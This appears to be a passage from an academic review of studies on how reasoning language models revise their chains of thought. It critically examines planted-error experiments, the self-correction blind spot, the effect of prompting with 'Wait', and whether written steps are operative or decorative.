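Traces with a shift of any kind were right 2.57% of the time, and traces without one 16.44% of the time. These figures pool three very different tasks, so the gap may not mean that changing course does serious damage. The numbers of shifts in this table follow from the rates that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report.

| Task | Traces | Traces with a shift | Right, with a shift | Right, without a shift |
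|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 83,200 | about 1,000 | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 320,000 | about 8,500 | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 320,000 | about 45,800 | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| All | 723,200 | about 55,300 | 2.57% | 16.44% |

About 83% of the shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. Even if shifts had no connection with accuracy within any task, traces with a shift would be right only about 5.2% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest, because so many traces with a shift are attempts at Rush Hour. The mix of tasks accounts for about four fifths of the gap in accuracy when the tasks are pooled.

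In mathematics alone, traces with shifts do over 18 points worse than those without, a larger gap than when the tasks are pooled. In crosswords, shifts go with better answers. A crossword answer has to fit a given number of letters, and the prompt told the model to reconsider if its answer failed this or another check, so the model may have had unusually clear reasons to change course. But the crossword result isn't secure, because the difference shrinks to about 3 points and is no longer statistically significant when the researchers compare attempts at the same clue. In another of their tables, which covers the same number of crossword traces, those with shifts do 6.2 points worse.

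The mathematics gap has a similar problem on a smaller scale. On a hard question, a model is more likely to reach a dead end and shift, and more likely to answer wrongly whether or not it shifts. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro allow for this with a regression that compares attempts at the same question, which cuts the gap from 18.4 points to 8.3. At individual temperatures, their adjusted estimates range from 0.3 to 6.2 points. Shifts are still associated with lower accuracy, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

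Some attempts at the same problem go worse than others, so attempts in which the model changes course can be right less often even if changing course helps. In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts, 30 contain a serious slip. The model detects 20 of these slips, changes course each time, and recovers in 5 cases. Attempts with a change of course are then right 25% of the time, compared with 87.5% (70 of 80) for the rest. Yet the changes did no harm and raised the number of right answers from 70 to 75.

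A similar worry applied to the comparison of R1-Zero's reflective and unreflective responses. Controlling for which problem the model was solving can't remove this worry, because the trouble that prompts a shift arises in the particular attempt. The mathematics prompt also limited the model to 750 tokens, so if it started again halfway through, it had fewer tokens left to finish.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable inference and not a mechanism for self-correction. Their evidence does count against the idea that shifts drive the model's success, since they are too rare and too seldom followed by a right answer. It can't show that they are only symptoms, because a well-timed correction is also a symptom of something having gone wrong. One of their own results fits this conclusion poorly. In mathematics, shifts were less common in traces where the model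 was more uncertain about its next token.

### Two rates for DeepSeek-R1

The same researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 to find out whether larger models behave differently. They report two incompatible rates for how often shifts occur. In the text, the rate is 0.00% to 0.25% of R1's traces, which is too few to draw conclusions about the accuracy of traces with a shift. In the main table, the rate is 4.96%, and R1 is right in 20.4% of traces with a shift and 54.3% of traces without one.

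A more detailed table supports the higher figure. It lists between 188 and 207 shifts in the 4,000 traces at each temperature. For the four temperatures used with the other models, the shifts total 793 in 16,000 traces, or 4.96%. The range in the text seems to be a mistake.

The accuracies are also strange. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version, got 98.4% of MATH-500 right and wrote about 2,200 tokens on average before its first answer. A prompt with a 750-token limit probably kept R1 from working as it usually does, so these results are poor evidence about how it corrects itself in long traces.

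### Asking for a second attempt

Models reconsider unprompted more often when an attempt is already going wrong. An experimenter can avoid this selection bias by making the model reconsider every time. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had their models answer each problem, then answer again after the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It rose by less than half a point in crosswords and hardly moved in Rush Hour. The paper also gives the number of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, from which one can work out how often each kind of change occurred in mathematics:

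| Model | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The small Qwen model was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy still improved because it started with more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Qwen2.5-7B was more selective about which answers it changed, though the researchers tested it on a much smaller sample. Llama was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

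A model can have equal rates and still be somewhat sensitive to its errors, because repairing a wrong answer requires finding the right one, while losing a right answer only requires abandoning it. Still, we would expect very different figures from a model that changed an answer on reconsideration only when it found something wrong.

The gain of 8.4 points also needs a control. If the second attempt had been a fresh try with the same chance of success, about as many answers would have changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. This is roughly what happened in crosswords, with 5,004 changes for the worse and 5,380 for the better. In mathematics there were 23,500 for the worse and 50,574 for the better, so the second attempts were more accurate. But every version of the prompt included an instruction to reconsider, so the comparison can't separate the effect of doubting the first answer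 from the effect of trying again.

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, found signs that simply trying again can explain much of the improvement after reconsidering. They had eight leading models of early 2025 write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people want to answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After failing an item, a model had to explain the failure, write itself advice and try again.

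The share of valid items rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. Yet in 97 of the 120 failures the researchers could classify, the model repeated the same kind of fault, such as copying an existing question. They infer that the gains came largely from the model producing valid items by chance.

Their figures for different kinds of advice support this. When a second attempt failed after a plain instruction to replace the item, it repeated the earlier fault in 88.8% of cases. With the model's own written advice, the figure was 83.6% to 84.7%, depending on the kind of advice. Writing down what had gone wrong therefore made little difference to how often a failed second attempt repeated the same fault. The task is unusual, and the automatic judges agreed only moderately with human annotators (a kappa of 0.54), so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

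### Early and late revision

*The Shape of Overthinking* examines when a revision happens, whereas the studies discussed so far consider only whether one does. Qwen3-8B made 100 attempts at each of the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The same model, with its reasoning mode switched off, then scored every line of the 6,000 traces for how likely it was to be a backtrack. A line counts as a backtrack if its score reaches a chosen threshold.

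When the threshold was between 20 and 40, at least one backtrack appeared in 93% to 96% of successful traces and 99.8% to 99.9% of failed ones. When it was 50 or 60, the figures were 77% to 84% for successful traces and about 98% to 99% for failed ones. Since nearly all successful traces contain a backtrack at the lower thresholds, backtracking can hardly be a sign of failure in itself.

The three studies count different things, so these rates don't conflict with the 5% that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found for R1 or with the 2% of reflections that were corrective.

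Longer traces are also more likely to be counted as containing a backtrack by accident. The median trace for the 2024 problems had 330 lines. If each line had only a 1% chance of being counted as a backtrack by accident, about 96% of traces of that length would contain at least one such line. A rate above 90% is therefore not very informative, and the timing of backtracks is more useful.

The first backtrack came earlier in successful traces. At the lower thresholds, its median position for the 2024 problems was about 2,000 words into a successful trace and 3,000 words into a failed one. In the last twentieth of a trace, 4% to 5% of lines in successful traces were backtracks, compared with 21% to 25% in failed ones. Failed traces also had more clusters of backtracks close together, about 4.7 per trace instead of 1.8. Results for the 2025 problems were similar.

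Early revision is thus compatible with success, while late, persistent revision is a sign of failure, though not necessarily a cause. The averages pool all the problems from a year, so failed traces come disproportionately from the hardest ones. A model that has found an answer it can confirm will also tend to stop, while one that keeps running into contradictions will go on revising until it reaches its length limit or settles for an answer. Late backtracking might then be an appropriate response to not having a good answer. This possibility makes no difference to a developer deciding when to cut a trace short, but it matters a great deal for whether the model is responding to reasons.

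*The Shape of Overthinking* includes an annotated example from one of the failed traces. The problem reduces to finding the smallest positive whole number m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². The model reaches an equation that has no solution, then writes that this contradicts Hensel's lemma, which guarantees a solution here, and that it must have made a mistake in expanding (2 + 17t)⁴ + 1. This was correct, because it had used 16 as the constant term instead of 2⁴ + 1, or 17.

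The model's final answer was 134. That number does make m⁴ + 1 divisible by 17², but so does 110, which is smaller. In the statistics, the four lines in which the model finds an earlier mistake count as a cluster of backtracks in a failed trace. Yet the model correctly diagnoses that mistake and has a good reason for the diagnosis. A different error made its final answer wrong.

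## Planted errors in the model's own text and in someone else's

A mistake is a reason for revision no matter who made it. For example, the fact that 3 × 18 is 54 is as much a reason to correct "44" in a user's message as in the model's own trace. A model that responds to this reason should correct the error about equally often in both places. Researchers can test this by planting the same error in each, so that they know where it is and don't have to wait for the model to make one.

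### One error under two headers

Chat models read a conversation as one continuous text, with headers marking the user's parts and the model's parts, so an experimenter can write under either header. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 is, and the planted text was "The answer is 3." The model corrected the answer to 2 when this text was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the text was in its own reply.

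The errors came from three datasets of increasing difficulty:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or the wrong way round.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school word problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 introduced one mistake into a worked solution to each, either in understanding the problem, in planning or in carrying out the plan.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems, with genuine errors from solutions that language models had written.

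Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as the proportional loss of accuracy when the error moves from the user's message to the model's reply:

> blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. On the word problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97.1%. A model that did equally well in both conditions would score 0. Dividing by accuracy on the user's errors is meant to separate failure to correct from lack of knowledge, since a model that can fix an error in the user's message evidently has the knowledge to do so.

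Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%, but results varied widely. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, and Mistral-Small from only 4.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own reply, so even a strong model can have this problem on easy questions.

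The two conditions differ in what would naturally come next as well as in whose text contains the error, so the result doesn't by itself show that models trust their own writing. A user who sends a question with an answer attached probably wants the model to check it, and the model has to reply. After "The answer is 3." in its own reply, the model has already answered and can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role from the position in the conversation, and makes no claim about authorship as such. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) explicitly asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review text with planted errors. A fresh session had no reliable advantage over a single review in the session that produced the text, though the study was small and its records were incomplete.

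High accuracy on the user's errors also doesn't prove that a model noticed them, since it could have ignored the attached answer and solved the problem itself. Even so, the error was an equally good reason to write more in both conditions, and whether the model did so depended heavily on something other than the error.

### Adding "Wait"

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the planted error in the model's reply and let the model continue. This reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without further training. Other words that often introduce a correction also helped, though less. The table gives average accuracy for the 14 models.

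| Condition | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

The word "Wait" contains no information about what is wrong or what the right answer is, so the models must already have been able to produce the right answer. The error alone didn't lead them to do so. A pupil who writes 1 + 1 = 3 and fixes it as soon as the teacher says "wait" can add, but looked again because of the teacher and not because of the error. On Lord's account of responding to reasons, such a model has the relevant know-how but doesn't manifest it until someone else prompts it.

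One thing can therefore start a correction while another determines its content. In these experiments, the word Tsui added started the correction, but the problem and the planted error may still have shaped what the model wrote next. Someone who reads "Wait, 1 + 1 is 2" in a trace sees the start and the content together and may assume the error caused both.

"Wait" appeared only after wrong text, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments on pre-training, so the word might make models change their answers whether or not they are wrong. This worry is realistic because Llama 3.1-8B changed many right answers to wrong ones when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro made it reconsider.

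Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some had negative ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B correctly answered 91.6% of the word problems when the error was in its own reply, compared with 88.9% when it was in the user's message. The Qwen3 models can run with reasoning mode on or off, so the two modes can be compared using the same parameters. Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the errors in its own reply with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised the recovery rate to 86.8%.

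Reasoning models often write "Wait" without being prompted. After a planted error in a word problem, QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait," 72.5% of the time. The error itself may be triggering the correction, which it didn't do in the ordinary models. But we can't tell how well QwQ distinguishes errors from sound solutions without knowing how often it writes "Wait," after a sound solution. After a trivial wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1 most often began with "No," (32.4% of the time), which is harder to explain as a word the model writes whether or not there is an error.

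### Explanations of the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the text used for fine-tuning. People who write example answers usually leave out their false starts, so a model trained on those answers has few corrections to imitate. In five standard fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no correction markers, and at least 95% of examples contained no more than one. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170, though some of this difference must come from the length of the traces.

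As a test, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which cut its blind spot by 76.0%. On the word problems, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own reply and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. The fall accounts for a small part of the reduction in the blind spot, but most of it comes from the model's improvement on its own errors. Over 98% of the traces were about subjects other than mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of rechecking. As with R1-Zero, rechecking more often doesn't necessarily mean rechecking at better times.

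Tsui also changed the model's internal state at the last token of the planted error to be more like the state the same error produced in a user's message. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the state in this direction, so the word seems to work in some other way.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and ask whether it fades or persists as the model generates more text. Their measure of this is ρ, the spectral radius of a matrix that carries the disturbance forward. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a marker word prompts correction if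 its strength κ, which lies between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold:

> κ > (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

These claims are inconsistent. If ρ is 1, the threshold is 0, and if ρ is 1.5, it is −0.2. Any marker with a strength above zero would therefore work wherever there is a blind spot, and a marker would need a minimum strength only where there is no blind spot to remove. The threshold therefore gives no reason for "But" to work less well than "Wait". Its proof also first derives that κ must be smaller than the threshold, then reverses the inequality.

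The theory also misdescribes the experiment it is meant to explain. Petrova and Vejsiu treat the user's error as fixed text and the model's error as a disturbance that arises during generation, but Tsui planted both errors as fixed text. The close match they report between their predictions and measured blind spots can't make up for these faults. Tsui's explanation from training data is better supported because the evidence for it includes an intervention.

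### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

A reasoning model's trace can go wrong over several paragraphs, not just in one step. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted longer passages in the traces of five R1-Distill models, which have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The problems covered mathematics, science and coding, and the passages were of four types:

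- uninformative passages, which ramble without mentioning anything specific to the problem
- irrelevant passages, which work on a completely different question
- misdirecting passages, which work on a slightly altered question, such as finding p(6) for one polynomial instead of p(8) for another
- incorrect passages, which work on the right question but reach a wrong answer

They first tested recognition by showing a model the question and passage and asking whether the passage was useful. Most models did well on every type except incorrect passages, and larger models did better. Incorrect passages are harder to recognise because the model has to check the working, and the instructions told it not to solve the problem itself.

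The researchers then tested recovery by placing the same passage at the start of the model's own trace and letting the model continue. Every model averaged over 70% accuracy without a planted passage and did worse with one. The largest relative drop in accuracy was 92%. Irrelevant passages were among the most harmful, even though the larger models recognised them almost perfectly.

Model size didn't help with short irrelevant passages. When the passage was the first tenth of an irrelevant trace, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest. In two other families, larger models also did no better than smaller ones, or did worse.

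The gap between recognition and recovery exists partly because the model received more help with recognition. For irrelevant passages, the recognition prompt asked whether the passage had solved the given question or a different one, while in its own trace the model had to raise that doubt itself. Tsui's ordinary models had similar difficulty with single errors, but the models tested here had already learned to write "Wait".

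A prompt to reconsider helped less than in Tsui's experiments. When Yang and colleagues added "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the planted passages, accuracy rose by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting passages, and by 2 to 13 points for the others. Even after the larger gains, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy. A general instruction to look out for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points.

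The researchers also read 30 successful and 30 failed responses that the largest model gave after short irrelevant passages. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed that it was working on the wrong problem. One trace includes the sentence "The initial question was about number theory, not geometry", which is a specific and correct reason to start again. In 28 of the failures, the model continued the irrelevant reasoning.

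Yet 29 of the 30 failures contained at least one "aha moment", in which the model stopped to re-evaluate its work. It checked steps within the irrelevant reasoning but not whether that reasoning addressed the question. A model might rightly correct an error about photosynthesis, for example, when the user had asked about a polynomial. Like Tony, who recognised most people's pain as a reason but not yours, the model may be sensitive to errors within a line of reasoning but miss that the whole line is a mistake.

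A more charitable interpretation is that the model might treat the planted passage as evidence of what it is supposed to be solving, because its own trace is normally about the user's question. Even then, it would be giving the passage more weight than the question itself, which is still in its input.

### Openings by the same model and by another

Tsui changed only the header above a text. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, changed who had written the text around an error, while keeping the error in the model's reply. Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then planted an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the original model continued. In a second condition, the opening came from a different model.

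The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for six of the seven models. QwQ and R1 are the reasoning models.

| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
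| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

The ordinary models recovered about equally often whoever had written the opening, so actual authorship mattered much less to them than the change of header had in Tsui's experiments. R1 did well in both conditions, and on MATH-500 it scored 90.0% in both, compared with 91.9% without a planted error. We would expect roughly this from a model that responds to the error itself.

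QwQ, by contrast, recovered almost three times as often after its own opening as after another model's. Silver and colleagues examined its continuations and found that the style of the opening affected whether QwQ began its usual self-evaluation. The kinds of error were the same in both conditions, so QwQ had comparable reasons to revise but often acted on them only when the opening was in a familiar style. The gap was smaller on MATH-500, where QwQ recovered 61.6% of the time after its own opening and 50.8% after the other model's.

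Some of the ordinary models' corrections included a specific reason. In one continuation, the model writes "However, the problem states that the discount is 30%, not 50%", and then recalculates. This fits support-driven revision, because the planted figure contradicts the problem and the model cites that contradiction. But the accuracy figures also include answers reached without mentioning an error, so they don't show how many corrections were of this kind.

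### What happens after an explicit correction

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, examined whether a model openly rejected a planted step and what it then concluded. They gave six open reasoning models multiple-choice questions and inserted false restatements of the options into their traces. Some restatements gave each option a different letter, and others put a mistake into the option the model had chosen. The prompt still contained the original options, so the model could find the error by comparing the two.

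A language model then judged whether each continuation explicitly corrected the planted step or followed it. Xiong and colleagues counted a response as faithful if the model corrected the step and kept its original conclusion, or followed the step and changed its conclusion to match. Responses that explicitly corrected the step were faithful more often than those that followed it. Models were especially likely to return to their original conclusion when the correction came near the end of a trace, perhaps because they had more sound reasoning to return to. So when these models wrote that a planted step was wrong, they often did disregard it in reaching their conclusion.

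The source of the trace made little difference to the averages. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, QwQ's responses were faithful 58.1% of the time in traces by other models and 59.3% in its own. QwQ was sensitive to style in Silver and colleagues' experiment, but the other traces here came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which are also reasoning models, so their style was probably more familiar.

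The form of the planted step mattered more. QwQ's responses were faithful 40.4% of the time when the relabelled options appeared as an ordinary continuation, and 68.8% of the time when the same kind of change appeared as backtracking. When models followed a planted step, they were also more likely to change their conclusion to match it if it was written as backtracking. Both versions were false, so a false step had more influence when it was phrased as a reconsideration.

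### Errors the models made themselves

The main objection to all these experiments is that planted text isn't what the model would have written, which could bias the results in either direction. Silver and colleagues point out that errors planted by another model are probably unlikely continuations for the model under test, which may make recovery artificially easy. A model could detect that the text is odd without detecting that it is wrong. Unfamiliar text can also disrupt a model's usual behavior, as it did with QwQ.

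A model's own errors may also be harder to correct because whatever caused the error can affect the check. Tsui used planted errors for this reason, since a model that misses its own error may lack the knowledge to correct it. Tsui also ran a smaller test with wrong solutions and factual errors that three small non-reasoning models had produced and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the collection.

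Llama-3.1-8B, for example, corrected 65.2% of the errors that GPT-4.1 planted in word problems when they appeared in the user's message. It corrected only 9.9% of one collection of its own mathematical errors when they appeared there. The problems in that collection were generally harder, but excluding the two most difficult sources raised the figure only to 12.4%. Moving the model's own errors into the user's message therefore left most of them uncorrected.

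Tsui treats the range of 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of these errors that the models knew enough to catch. But some of the successes may have come from solving the problem again with better luck. The figures also don't measure how often the models correct themselves in ordinary use, because the collections contained only errors the models had failed to correct.

A more natural test would be to find the mistakes in reasoning models' unaltered traces and record how often the models go back to them. Yang and colleagues considered this but chose planted passages because it is hard to locate, or even define, every mistake in a long trace. Silver and colleagues suggest a compromise for models that researchers run themselves. At some point in a solution, the researcher selects a wrong continuation that the model gives a high probability, then lets the model continue. The error is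 then one the model could easily have made, and the researcher still knows where it is.

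## Altering single steps to see what depends on them

When a model reaches the right answer despite a planted error, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model corrected the error or ignored it. Researchers can learn more by altering one step and reading what the model writes directly afterwards. If the later text changes to match, the step is operative, which means later steps or the answer causally depend on it. A step is decorative if altering or removing it has almost no effect on the answer.

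Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, applied this method to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. They wanted a moderately difficult task. The model may be able to add such numbers without writing anything down, so it's an open question whether it uses the steps it writes. The manuscript is marked as submitted to COLM 2026, a conference on language models, with no record of acceptance. It also served as Daniel Kang's master's report at Brown University.

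### One sum with one digit changed

For 111 + 435, the trace goes through these steps:

1. split 435 into 400, 30 and 5
2. 111 + 400 = 511
3. 511 + 30 = 541
4. 541 + 5 = 546
5. state that the sum is 546
6. repeat 546 in a note about what to output

The researchers produced 256 traces that differed only in their numbers, using a format that follows the model's usual way of setting out a sum. They then changed one digit in a step. In step 3, for example, they replaced 511 with 611 but left step 2 alone, so the text read "111 + 400 = 511, 611 + 30 =" and the model had to supply the next number. If the model works from the altered number, it should write 641. If it writes 541, it must be getting that number from somewhere else.

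The model carried the altered number forward 39.3% of the time on average over five steps, but only 21.1% of the time in step 3. Even in step 5, where it only has to copy the total from the line before, it copied an altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. The researchers infer that when it gave the original total, the model had already computed its answer independently of the trace. But it could instead have redone 541 + 5, which was still in the text.

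The count leaves out some of what the model was doing because it records only the likelier number at each step. At many steps, the model gave a fair probability to both the original number and the one that followed from the alteration. The average also depends on the set-up. With other prompts, and with a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, most steps carried the alteration forward either nearly always or almost never.

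### Four ways to continue

In a second experiment, the researchers let the model finish the trace after the alteration. Two people read 60 of the continuations and sorted them into four kinds. A language model then labelled all 3,072.

| What the model does | Example | Labelled by hand | Labelled by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction: says a step is wrong and changes it | Queries 112 + 100 = 812, then gives 212 | 73.3% | 66.6% |
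| Follow-through: carries the error to the end | 352 + 70 = 822, so the sum is 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery: adds a step that absorbs the error | 252 + 175 becomes 252 + 500 − 325 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: reasons with the error, then gives the right total anyway | Steps lead to 601, but the sum is 901 | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The hand-labelled cases came from only five sums, each altered in 12 places, so the percentages are rough. The labelling model was instructed to count a correction whenever the continuation began by acknowledging the error, for instance with "wait" or a question mark. The 66.6% therefore largely measures how often continuations opened with a sign of doubt.

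Explicit correction was by far the most common response. The researchers are cautious about what this shows, though it seems to favour the view that the model responds to reasons. In the table's first example, the model is adding 156 to 112. It may have rejected 812 because 112 + 100 isn't 812, which would be support-driven revision. But it may also have expected a total of 268 from the start and rejected 812 because it couldn't lead there, which would be answer-driven revision. The model could write exactly the same sentence in either case. A trace can show that a model is justifying an answer it already had, but a sensible-looking correction can't rule this out.

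Overrides do show that the model used something other than the written steps. In the example, the model is adding 753 to 148, and the altered trace runs through 548 and 598 to 601. The model then writes that the sum is 901, adds a question mark, and starts to recalculate. The total of 901 is right but doesn't follow from any of the three sums before it, so the model must have obtained it another way, before writing any reason to doubt 601.

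Kang, Musker and colleagues also treat recoveries as justifications of a known answer, but their example doesn't establish this. They changed the 100 in 252 + 100 to 500, and the model continued with "− 325", which brings the total back to 427. The model didn't need to know that total to find 325, because it could subtract the 175 given in the question from 500. The line it produced is an odd but correct way to add 175.

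### Two copies of the same number

The number 511 appears twice in the trace, once as the result of step 2 and again at the start of step 3. The researchers altered each copy separately and then both together. The table shows how often the model wrote 641 instead of 541 after each change.

| Text before the model's next number | Writes 641 |
|---|---|
| 111 + 400 = **611**, 511 + 30 = | 9.4% |
| 111 + 400 = 511, **611** + 30 = | 21.1% |
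| 111 + 400 = **611**, **611** + 30 = | 100% |

These figures are evidence about what makes the model depart from the written steps. The right total is 546 in all three rows. If the model rejected 611 only because it clashed with an expected total, it should have rejected it in the last row too, unless the second alteration also changed the total it expected. But the two copies agree only in the last row. A disagreement between copies is a good reason for doubt, because at least one of them must be wrong.

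When the copies disagree, the model usually takes its next number from a third source. Kang, Musker and colleagues think it uses the two numbers in the question and their total to work out what the intermediate result has to be, and they call this a clear case of justification. However, it could get 541 from 111 + 430 without using the total. In that case, the mismatch may make the model depart from the text, while the number it writes instead comes from the question.

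The last row shows less than it seems to about whether the model can spot a wrong sum. The text falsely states that 111 + 400 is 611, but 611 + 30 is 641, so a careful adder could write 641 and then object to the earlier line. The test records only the next number, so it would miss that objection.

### An intervention that changes the mechanism

Altering a number is a poor way to find out whether a model normally relies on it if the model stops relying on numbers that look wrong. Kang, Musker and colleagues tested whether this happens by intervening inside the network, mainly on step 3.

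A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates an internal state for that token. The researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the internal state of "511" at a single layer with one from the trace of a different sum, in which 611 was the correct number. When they did this at any layer from 5 to 19, the model mostly wrote 641. At earlier or later layers, it mostly wrote 541.

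The replacement presumably fails at late layers because the model has finished using the number by then. To explain the failure at early layers, the researchers suggest that the first few layers compare the number with the rest of the trace and mark it as doubtful, and that the model then avoids it. A replacement made after this comparison would not be marked. Another possibility is that, by the middle layers, the replacement state also carries information about the sum it came from, such as its next result, 641.

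The second test concerned attention, which determines how much each token draws on every earlier one. The researchers recorded attention patterns from 20 other sums, with and without an altered number, and forced the model to use those patterns while it processed the altered traces.

| Attention pattern during step 3 | Carries the altered number forward |
|---|---|
| Whatever the model chooses | 21.1% |
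| Fixed, from traces with an altered number | 14.7% |
| Fixed, from unaltered traces | 73.3% |

Forcing an attention pattern on the model could disturb it, but the middle row controls for that. When the model was made to distribute its attention as in an ordinary trace, it used the altered number more than three times as often. The model therefore probably relies on step 3 much more in ordinary traces than the 21.1% suggests. The effect was less clear at other steps. At step 5, for example, the model carried the alteration forward less often under both fixed patterns than when its attention was not fixed.

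In a further test, the researchers took a direction in the model's internal states that others had found to increase backtracking and subtracted it from the state of the altered number. The model then carried the altered number forward 56.6% of the time, while subtracting random directions made no meaningful difference. The researchers regard the result as inconclusive because altered and unaltered numbers hardly differed on average along this direction, which they had hoped would mark doubt.

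This sensitivity makes it harder to measure how a trace normally works, but it's fairly encouraging as evidence of responsiveness to reasons. The model relies on 611 much less when the number contradicts the previous line than when the two agree, and this happens in its internal processing whether or not it then writes "Wait".

### Evidence for each kind of revision

Older models give some evidence that explicit corrections depend on support. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, planted wrong numbers in solutions to school word problems and separated recoveries in which the model identified the error from silent ones. They checked that each error would have led to a wrong answer if the model had carried it through. For GPT-4, they compared errors in three places:

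- copying errors, where the right number had already appeared in the question or the solution
- calculation errors, where the wrong number was the first appearance of a new result
- repeated calculation errors, where the same wrong result appeared twice

Explicit recoveries were most common after copying errors and least common after repeated ones. Silent recoveries depended much less on the kind of error. All three kinds of error conflict with the right answer, so a model that revised only because of that conflict should have corrected them about equally often. GPT-4's explicit corrections varied with the evidence in the text, much as GPT-OSS-20B relied on 611 when it appeared twice. As with GPT-OSS-20B, a repeated error might also have changed the answer the model predicted, so the result suggests, but does not prove, that GPT-4 revised in response to the evidence.

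Yee and colleagues also compared small errors, which added 1 to a number, with large ones, which added 101. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often from large errors. With large errors, GPT-4 made more explicit recoveries and fewer silent ones, while Claude 3 Opus made many more silent recoveries and slightly fewer explicit ones. The researchers conclude that separate mechanisms produce explicit and silent recoveries. If so, a model's rate of correct answers after a planted error reflects two abilities, only one of which appears in the trace.

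Comparing easy and hard problems provides evidence on the other side. Answer-driven revision should fail on hard problems, where a model can't predict the answer in advance, while support-driven revision should hold up better if the individual steps are simple. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in models' correct solutions and let the models continue. Gemma-2-9B, a small model without reasoning training, then answered wrongly in 3.9% of cases on school word problems and 64.5% on long arithmetic expressions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were about 12% and 78%.

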